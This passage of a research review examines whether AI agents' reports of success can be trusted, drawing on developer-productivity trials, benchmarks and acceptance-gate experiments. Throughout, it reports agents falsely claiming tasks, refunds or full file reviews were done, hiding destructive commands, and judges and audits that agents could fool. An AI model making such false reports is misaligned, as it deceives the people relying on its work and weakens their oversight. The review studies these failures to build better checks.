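The samples also left out everyone who was still waiting, because they covered only completed appointments. A team that reruns only the tasks its agents have marked as done would similarly miss tasks that an agent dropped without recording them.

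### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Self-reports can also be wrong when nobody gains from the error. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had known for five years on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers earned $150 an hour, which gave them no obvious reason to overstate how much the tools helped.

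Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

The developers also reported the task times themselves, writing them down after each task. The researchers used screen recordings to verify that developers had followed the rule on AI use, and labelled 143 hours of them to see where the time went. After each task, a developer only had to say how long it had just taken, and the researchers compared these times across the randomly assigned conditions, whereas the final estimate required the developer to imagine how long the same work would have taken under the other condition. The form and timing of a self-report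 can therefore matter a good deal, even when the same person provides it.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

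*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an average time saving of about 6%, and 12% for tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If that difference is real, the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data can't show by how much. Agents have improved considerably since then. Other evidence also suggests a speedup but doesn't establish its size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster, but also earlier studies of code completion that found little or no effect despite favourable impressions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, finds that reported benefits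 are more consistently positive when studies measure perceptions than when they use objective measures. Self-reports are nevertheless the most common evidence on developer productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The respondents differed from the people in the trials and used newer tools, so comparing the survey with the trials doesn't show how much the respondents exaggerated. But seven gave at least two answers that put the increase in the value of their work at tenfold or more. METR could check public output for two of the seven and judged that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected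 for a known bias, or overcorrected.

### Where the comparison with coding agents is weak

An auditor in Gujarat could foresee a repeat measurement and decide that a false reading wasn't worth the risk. A coding agent has no salary to lose, and by default it doesn't remember last week's tasks, so how carefully it reports depends largely on its training. If a team reruns a fifth of its agents' work and finds many false successes, it can correct the record for those tasks, but the same model will probably make the same kinds of claim next week unless someone retrains it, replaces it, or changes its instructions or harness. Warning the agent that someone will check its work might help, but the auditors' behaviour is weak evidence for this because they had money at stake.

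Training could still produce a similar pattern in AI agents. Inventing a plausible reading cost the auditors less than taking a sample, and inventing a test result likewise takes an agent fewer steps than running the test. If training doesn't distinguish invented results from real ones, it may favour the invented ones. But the size of the gap in Gujarat can't be used to estimate the gap for AI agents.

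METR's trial is less comparable to agents' self-reports. Its developers misjudged how long a task would have taken under the other condition, which they could not observe, whereas an agent that reports passing tests can usually run them and read the output. It is unclear whether anything like misperception causes agents' false claims. Either way, a team can calculate its summary from the harness's log instead of asking the agent how the work went.

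## Benchmarks that compare agents' claims with hidden results

Benchmarks let researchers directly measure the gap between an agent's report and its actual result. The agent works on a task until it decides to stop, then reports either success or that something is missing. A program checks the outcome. In coding benchmarks it usually runs hidden tests, and in customer service benchmarks it may compare the final contents of a database with what they should be. Researchers can use the claims and results from all runs to calculate v, the share of success reports that are correct.

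### Customer-service agents and the database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecom company. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. By that measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed. In a typical false success, the agent tells a passenger that a refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of one.

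Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for claims of success, such as "successfully", and admissions of failure, such as "unable to process". Advani labelled the 616 runs with only claims as false successes and the 753 with only admissions as honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both or neither. In a sample of 200 labelled runs, a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

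The 616 false successes are 36% of the failed runs but only 6% of all runs. A team with a dashboard would rather know how often a success report is false. If every successful run also claimed success, there were 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 success claims, and 7% of them were false. Counting the ambiguous messages as claims too would raise this to about 11%. The same conversion works for each type of customer:

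| | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Share of all runs | Share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% | 7% |

The telecom figure is unusually low. In these tasks the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so if the agent falsely claims the problem is fixed, the customer may say otherwise in the next message. Counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would raise the share to only 21%, so unclear wording probably can't explain the whole difference. But telecom is the only domain of this kind in tau2-bench, it has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. Advani therefore treats the effect of an independent check as a hypothesis.

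The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model reasoned at length before it answered, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue that an action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

### Judges that read the transcript

Many teams use an LLM judge to catch such failures. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and scored them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

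The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when it read the run without the agent's closing message. With the closing message it scored 0.58, and adding the full task specification raised that to 0.63.

The judges seem to have relied heavily on tone. Advani also compared their scores for false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a sound judge should find them about equally suspicious, which would give an AUROC near 0.5. The actual AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges were much more likely to recognise a failure if the agent admitted it.

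A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks missing from its training data. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also needs training examples from the domain where it will be used. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC was below 0.7.

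Advani's other dataset comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payments. Agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, agents had marked 75.8% as successes. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

In the AppWorld entries, the status field carried almost no information for two of the four agent designs. Those two never wrote "fail". They wrote "success" 2,602 times and otherwise left the field empty, so an entry showed only that the agent had reached the end of its work. Advani excluded both designs from the 75.8% figure. The other two designs wrote "fail" 454 times, and the task had failed each time. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those entries were false.

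### What a pass on the agent's own tests is worth

Coding agents tend to stop once their own tests pass. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well passing those tests indicates that the code works. They gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features taken from the histories of real projects. Each feature is built in two to ten stages. The agent receives one specification at a time and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent is not told the results.

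The agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds before seeing the agent's tests = 0.504 / 0.496 ≈ 1.02

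odds after seeing them pass = 0.527 / 0.473 ≈ 1.11

likelihood ratio = 1.11 / 1.02 ≈ 1.1

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability that good work passes the agent's tests divided by the probability that bad work does. The figures above imply that the agent's tests ended in a pass for about 77% of good stages and 70% of bad ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass gives no information about whether the work is good. The observed ratio of 1.1 raises the probability of success from about 50% by about two points, while a ratio of 10 would have raised it to 91%.

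The total variation distance between good and bad stages, based only on whether the agent's tests passed, is only about 0.07. Under Guo and colleagues' bound, any gate that uses only this evidence would have error rates that sum to at least 0.93.

Agents might pass both their own tests and the hidden tests more often on easy stages, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage. The hidden tests passed for 52.9% of the agents whose own tests ended in a pass and 47.9% of those whose tests ended in a failure, so a failure was weak evidence too. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its changes or older than them, but it ran the test on the original code to confirm this in only 23.

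The result of the previous stage predicted success on the hidden tests far better than the agents' own tests did. Agents passed the hidden tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. When their own tests passed, the figures were 71.3% and 24.5%, an increase of at most two points. But in 95% of cases where the previous stage had failed, agents never noticed the earlier error.

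Too little testing seems to be only part of the explanation. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification, but 45% of those stages still failed. An agent can test the right behaviour but expect the wrong result. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark of long coding tasks, describes a Qwen agent that reversed the arguments of a standard email command. This contradicted the official specification in its workspace but matched a test the agent had written. In another run, a Claude agent's page-layout program passed every public test but computed the sizes of some elements incorrectly. That feature had two public test cases and 22 hidden ones.

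### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found a similarly weak signal in a much easier setting. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests from 140 open-source Python projects and ran ten agents on them. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent doesn't remember the earlier requests, but it works on the code produced for them. A hidden check runs after every submission, and the chain continues whether or not the submission passes.

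The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. The hidden check failed 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those where the agent's own tests had just passed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Because most of the work was good anyway, a pass was still followed by a correct result about 92% of the time, compared with 53% in FeatureArc. The typical request needed changes to 73 lines, whereas a typical FeatureArc stage needed 426 lines of source code. A success report can therefore be quite reliable even when the tests behind it do little to separate good work from bad.

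Written claims were no more useful. In 600 submissions from earlier runs with five models, the agent claimed success in 79.3% of those that failed the hidden tests and 69.7% of those that passed. Most of this gap came from Claude Fable 5, which often finished good work without saying much. For the other four models, the rates were about 83% and 80%.

Even a small failure rate adds up over a long project. By the end of the 20 requests, only 51% of chains passed all the hidden tests. Agents introduced a new failure in 6.6% of requests when the existing code was sound and in 15.8% when it already contained a failure. Part of this difference arises because harder requests cluster together. To control for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on correct code written by the projects' developers. The failure rate fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, though for one model the difference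 could be due to chance. So v can decline during a project even if the agent's reporting doesn't change, because undetected errors accumulate.

In one chain, an agent added three shortcuts for defining commands to a library. At the next request, it looked through the project's history, saw that the shortcuts were new, and decided it had no older behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them and reported that all 41 application tests passed, but the rewrite broke two hidden tests for the feature it had just built.

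Cuadron and Gupta also tested newer judges. Advani's judges were models from 2024 and 2025 that could only read a record, while Cuadron and Gupta had ten recent models review finished code and let them write and run their own tests. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer's acceptance rates for correct and wrong code differed by at most about 15 points. By contrast, telling the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving it one attempt at repair, raised the completion rate for whole chains from 51% to 59%.

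### Two studies that found little over-claiming

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Dhuri tested four coding agents on small web applications, with and without a file of coding rules. Dhuri counted an over-claim when an agent reported the task complete but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Agents over-claimed in 11 of 504 steps, or 11 of 209 completion claims.

All 11 cases came from one agent, Codex CLI, when it had the rules file. One rule required a special key in any request that a client might send twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the application that the task hadn't mentioned, so the hidden tests, which never sent the key, failed, while the agent's own tests passed. Dhuri considers the agent's reading of the rule defensible, so it is debatable whether these reports were false or the hidden tests were based on a different reading of the task. The 11 cases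 also came from only four projects, because later steps inherited the problem.

The total is low partly because of the design. Without the rules file, the agents passed 98% of the hidden tests on average, so they had few failures to misreport. The definition is also lenient, since an agent that reported completion while failing 40% of the hidden tests would not count.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and harness small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. This is encouraging, but an agent that over-claimed 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing so in 12 runs. Parikh separately compared agents' messages with command logs to find runs where the agent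 claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from the denominator. Let f be the share of tasks that fail, c the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and s the share of real successes that it reports as such. The false share of all success reports is then

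1 − v = f·c / (f·c + (1 − f)·s)

Benchmarks usually publish c, but a team that reads success reports needs 1 − v. *Multi-step SWE* gives f and c for several recent models, counting a report as false if it calls a failed step complete and names no failing check or missing requirement. Assuming that agents report all their real successes (s = 1), the last column follows:

| | Steps that fail (f) | Failed steps reported as complete (c) | False share of completion reports (1 − v) |
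|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 83% |

The formula also shows that drift can come from a change in the work alone. With Advani's c of 36%, 7% of success reports are false when the agent fails 17.5% of its tasks. If the team moves on to harder tasks and the agent fails half of them, that share rises to 26%, even though the agent is as candid about its failures as before.

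Newer models can still have high rates, since these three range from 26% to 82%. Their higher success rates do improve v, because they have fewer failures to misreport. Comparing the 2024 AppWorld rate with these figures wouldn't show a trend in honesty, because the tasks, harnesses and definitions all changed along with the models.

The rate of false success claims also varies with the kind of task. In AppWorld, agents claimed success in 94.5% of failures with a music app but 65.2% with a shopping app. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task requires a definite action such as placing an order.

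Agents overclaim especially often on long reading tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked their tool calls to see which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. It explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 27.5%. A hidden test of the final product might not detect this, because a partial review can still find the important problems. However, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

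The definition of a false claim can change which model ranks best. In the incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage 9.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 usually neither claimed full coverage nor disclosed the gap, which Claude Opus 5 never did. If these omissions also count as misleading, Grok-4.6's rate rises to 76%, while Claude Opus 5's stays at 59% and becomes the lowest of the 12 models.

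Agents also differ in how they phrase a result. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI claimed completion in 74 of 108 steps. Claude Code claimed it in only 18 of 180, though it reported passing tests in 161. A script that searched for "complete" would miss most of Claude Code's positive reports.

Instructions can also change how an agent words its claims. *Truthgate* (2026), a small pilot study, gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters tasks whose tests could not all pass. When told to report if the tests conflicted in this way, the model admitted failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it declared 4 of 12 runs done but disclosed the problem in its report each time. With an earlier version of the prompt, a label based only on the record of actions marked nine runs as false claims, even though the model had stated in all nine that it had changed the contradictory test.

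### From benchmarks to ordinary work

A company can't apply any of these values of v to its own dashboard. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate models, and that choice sets f, which strongly affects v. The false share could be much lower than any in the table above for a team whose agents mostly update dependencies, and higher for a team that hands over whole features.

Benchmark tasks also have an unusually clear definition of success. Cuadron and Gupta had language models write each specification from the tests that would later grade it, and models from three families had to agree that the specification matched the tests. Most real requests are vaguer, and the people who write them may not know exactly what they want until they see the result. Hidden tests can also be wrong. A model re-examined doubtful cases among the study's 4,787 failures and attributed 795 to faulty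 tests.

These experiments mostly leave out users. In FeatureArc, nobody comments on the agent's work between stages, but at Tencent, where several of FeatureArc's authors work, 43.5% of 8,728 coding episodes included a follow-up message from the user. Some of those messages presumably corrected a false report before anyone built on it. Only records of real sessions can show how often this happens, or how often users skip checking the work because a report sounds confident.

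Finally, a pass rate counts all failures equally. An agent that reports a feature as complete gets the same mark whether the feature mishandles one rare input or doesn't run at all. Dhuri's threshold of half the hidden tests is one attempt to separate these cases, but the result depends on how many tests someone happened to write for each part of the task.

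## Experiments that change who decides whether work is accepted

In a benchmark, a false claim of success usually has no consequences, because nothing acts on it. In ordinary use, a person or a program has to decide whether to keep each change, and the agent's next change builds on the result. Two experiments from July 2026 gave agents the same task several times and varied who or what made that decision.

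### A website with simulated visitors

Park and Choi, two independent researchers, had an agent edit a small web application to get more visitors to sign up. The idea came from a real consumer website where an agent had run in a loop for about six weeks. That agent decided for itself whether each cycle counted as progress. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

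In the experiment, the agent could change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text. No ordinary test can confirm that such a change works, and a company would normally find out by watching its visitors. Park and Choi replaced the visitors with a simulator. After each change, it measured the page's size, the number of sign-up steps, the length of the text, and whether the page had a clear button inviting people to sign up. It used these measurements to calculate a probability of signing up, then counted the sign-ups in a fixed group of simulated users. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count never changed by chance.

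The agent worked in an isolated software environment with no network route to the simulator. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's server. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output for that string and never found it.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a gate accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version and gave the agent a reason. Park and Choi compared three gates. The first relied on the agent's own verdict and accepted any change the agent had made and argued for. The second was an LLM judge, a stronger model than the agent, which read the complete files, the exact changes, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. Park and Choi instructed it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned it that decorative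 additions can make a page heavier and put visitors off. The third accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose, regardless of the agent's account.

Each gate ran three times for six cycles, starting from about 33 sign-ups. The published rates imply the following counts, where a bad change is one that did not raise the number of sign-ups:

| | Agent's own verdict | LLM judge | Simulator |
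|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Bad changes accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Good changes rejected | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Best live version (average sign-ups) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final live version (average sign-ups) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

Park and Choi's percentages have different bases. They report that 56% of all 54 cycles, across the three gates, produced no gain. The judge's headline error rate of 44% is the share of its nine accepted changes that were bad. The judge accepted 40% of the bad changes it saw and rejected 37.5% of the good ones.

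With so few changes, the result is compatible with a moderately useful judge, but also with one that can't tell good changes from bad. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would let through four or fewer bad ones about 32% of the time. The simulator's perfect record isn't evidence of accuracy, because the same count was used both to accept changes and to grade those decisions.

When the agent's own verdict decided whether a change was accepted, the live site ended on average 19% below the best version it had reached. In one run, the agent removed two steps from the sign-up process, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step, which together raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition reduced sign-ups slightly, and the run ended at 91. The agent had described all six changes as improvements, but its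 judgement was good only while the site still had obvious faults to fix.

Constant confidence of this kind also appears elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial, although an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The erosion also occurs outside websites. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert instructions for a task without outside feedback. On one benchmark, their average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after thirty.

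### When a judge can see the evidence

The judge's reasons for its wrong verdicts were mostly sensible. It accepted a restyled page header with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the page size and text length from the files, but not how strongly the simulated visitors would react to either.

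Park and Choi tested this explanation with a control task, in which the page had to meet five stated requirements that anyone with the files could check, such as having an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge now made no errors. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the changes it accepted had been useless. The gate based on the agent's own verdict still accepted every change, half of which achieved nothing.

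Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors would behave and kept it from the judge, so one could object that the judge was bound to lose the main task. They reply that real visitors are also hard to predict, citing research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible made no difference or did harm. They accept that the size of the gap depends on their simulator's settings and claim only that a gap exists, which seems about as much as the experiment can support.

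Studies in other settings also find that the information a judge has can matter more than how capable it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judge models written claims to check, with or without the source text. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but all three scored between 56% and 59% without the source and between 77% and 80% with it, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary material can also make answers worse. In a test of instruction following, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. They met 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when the model was told to revise but given no feedback.

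An evaluator can also check the result of an agent's work directly instead of reading a record of it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the final state of the software agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge that read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95.

Checking the outside state doesn't always work better than reading the agent's record. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had a judge model decide whether agents had caused harm, such as leaking a file. They gave the same model either the record of the agent's actions or read-only access to the environment the agent had changed. Of 127 confirmed harms, the judge found 99 from the environment and 76 from the record. It found 33 only from the environment and 10 only from the record. Most of those 10 involved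 an agent that followed a harmful instruction without leaving a visible trace in the environment. Reading the environment also produced more false alarms, 14 in 86 harmless cases compared with 6 from the record.

Combining two separate verdicts worked better than giving one judge both the agent's record and access to the environment. On one benchmark, a judge with both made about half as many tool calls as a judge with only the environment, apparently because it relied on the agent's record instead of checking for itself. Teams that attach the agent's work report to whatever they ask a reviewer to inspect may therefore get a less thorough review.

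The outside measure may be a poor proxy. When Park and Choi's agent removed an email verification step, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts. This counted as a mistake in the experiment, though many companies would agree with the judge.

### A sealed audit for game-playing programs

Guo and colleagues had agents write programs to play Atari video games and revise them, along with their own tests, over ten rounds. The researchers measured real performance in 30 hidden games per run, under conditions the agent could not observe, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

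Seven models each worked on five games without any protection. All 35 combinations ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but in 15 of them the program played worse than random.

The proposed remedy is called SEAL, for sealed exogenous acceptance loop. A round starts with a current program and its tests. The agent submits a new version of both, and the harness rejects it at once if it fails basic validity checks. Otherwise, the harness runs the agent's tests and logs the score, which has no influence on the verdict. It then runs the current and the new program on a fixed set of hidden games, the audit, which is separate from the games used to measure real performance. Let b be the current program's average audit score and c the new program's. The harness accepts the new version if

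c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ·|b|)

The slack δ allows for a small decline. It is a fixed share ρ of the current score, but never less than δ_min. If the new version fails this check, the harness keeps the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted the submission.

If ρ is 10%, δ_min is 1 and the current program scores 20, then δ is 2. The harness would accept a new program that scores 18.5 and reject one that scores 17.

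The most complete results are for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player 30.5. The table gives the average real score over three runs, with half the distance between the best and worst run:

| Model | No protection | Agent's own tests, with rollback | Audit, scores revealed | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
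| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 11.4 ± 10.1 | 13.5 ± 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 12.7 ± 7.7 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | timed out | 17.5 ± 6.1 | 20.9 ± 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 15.2 ± 7.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests both without protection and under SEAL. A dashboard based on those tests would have shown no difference, even though the model's real score was about twice as high under SEAL.

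The average rose for all six models, which makes pure chance an unlikely explanation. The evidence for any one model is much weaker. Gemini is the only model whose spreads are small enough to guarantee that its worst run under SEAL beat its best unprotected run. The Doubao runs under SEAL were 52 points apart. On three other games, with four models each, SEAL raised the score in nine of twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one. Both ties were in Pong, where two models got the lowest possible score with or without SEAL, since a gate can only preserve a good program if the model writes one.

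Guo and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' own tests. One condition allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each condition, four of the six models had a lower average than with no protection. Neither condition compared the new program with the current one. An agent can add demanding tests for situations that rarely occur in real play, and a program that beats a trivial opponent can still be much worse than the version it replaces.

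SEAL does make that comparison, but it can still accept harmful updates. In a longer run with DeepSeek, it accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the real score never recovered. The slack also lets losses accumulate, because the rule compares each candidate only with the previous version. With ρ at 10%, ten accepted declines of 10% each would leave a program with about 35% of its original audit score. *Regimes* (2026) describes this problem in a similar system, where a series of changes that each pass the gate can leave the agent no better than it was partway through. A team could guard against this by also comparing each candidate with the best version so far.

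Chance variation in scores also makes acceptance decisions less reliable. *SAGE* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions. On one benchmark, a simple gate had a regression rate of 42.8%. Comparing the old and new versions item by item, and accepting the new one only if it passed a statistical test, reduced the rate to zero.

### How much comes from rollback

SEAL differs from no protection in several ways at once. The harness can restore an earlier version, someone other than the agent controls the check, and the agent doesn't see the scores. A team would want to know which of these it needs, because rollback is easy to add and a good independent audit may not be.

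The condition that combined the agent's own tests with rollback helps to answer this, but the two sets of results disagree. The main experiment did not give every condition the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that did. These are the averages for the four models that appear in both:

| | No protection | Agent's own tests, with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
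| Main experiment | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Equal number of attempts | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

In the main experiment, rollback based on the agent's own tests achieved about a quarter of SEAL's gain. In the experiment with equal attempts, it achieved about four fifths. Much of the discrepancy comes from GPT-5.5, which scored 7.2 with this rollback method in one experiment and 19.9 in the other. There were too few runs to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

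Equal attempts matter because a rejection can prompt more work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that after a simulated user rejected a finished task, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and nearly always changed files again. Some of any gate's benefit may come from this extra work, regardless of how accurate its verdicts are.

In the smaller comparison, rollback helped because agents often found a good program and then overwrote it. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but unprotected programs then lost an average of 6.9 points, compared with 0.5 for rollback based on the agent's own tests and 0.4 for SEAL.

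Park and Choi found a similar result in an early version of their experiment, where rejected changes stayed live and the final number of sign-ups did not distinguish the three gates. Jarmak makes a related distinction between an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, and an effective gate, which can stop the work. But rollback has no effect if the gate never rejects anything. Park and Choi's self-verdict gate could restore an earlier version, as the other gates could, but it never did.

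### Independence and secrecy

The comparison between the self-test gate and the audit with revealed scores is probably the cleanest test of independence in Guo and colleagues' data, though they don't emphasise it. Both allow rollback and let the agent see scores, so the main difference is who controls the check. The independent audit gave the higher average for four of the five models with results for both, and its overall average was 15.0, compared with 9.6 for the self-test gate. This suggests that independence adds something beyond rollback, although the number of attempts was again not equal.

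Agents judged their own work better in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, than in these two experiments. Each model made eight attempts at a task and forecast how well each would do. Choosing the attempt with the best forecast achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, and choosing by the score on development cases, which the agent could use while it worked, achieved 50%. The version an agent chose to submit scored on average less than two points below its best. Agents that can measure their progress on realistic cases may therefore need an independent gate less than agents that must guess what visitors want or how a hidden game behaves.

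The evidence on secrecy is more mixed. Revealing the audit scores after each rejection lowered the average for five of the six Breakout models and left the sixth unchanged. The overall average was 9.1 without protection, 15.4 with revealed scores and 21.5 under SEAL, so revealing the scores removed about half of SEAL's gain. GPT-5.5 lost nearly all of its gain, while Gemini lost very little. Doubao, whose runs were the most erratic, accounts for about 60% of the total loss. Without Doubao, the audit with revealed scores keeps about three quarters of SEAL's gain.

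Park and Choi also removed the numbers from their simulator gate's feedback, so that the agent learned only the verdict. The final average was 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when the agent saw the numbers. Each condition had three runs and their results overlapped, so the comparison shows no clear effect.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on agents that train machine learning models. On eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as, or slightly better than, agents that saw exact scores. Seeing exact scores did no visible harm either, since performance on a separate hidden dataset kept pace with those scores. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means.

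The size of the audit probably explains part of the difference. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets with at least 5,000 examples, whereas a software team might have a few dozen hidden tests. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulates an attacker that repeatedly submits changes and sees the exact audit score each time. The attacker pushed the score misleadingly high in all 20 runs with audits of up to 800 items, but never with 3,200 or more. Rounding the scores also stopped the attack. A long series of accepted and rejected edits can have a similar effect even when a coding agent isn't trying to game the audit.

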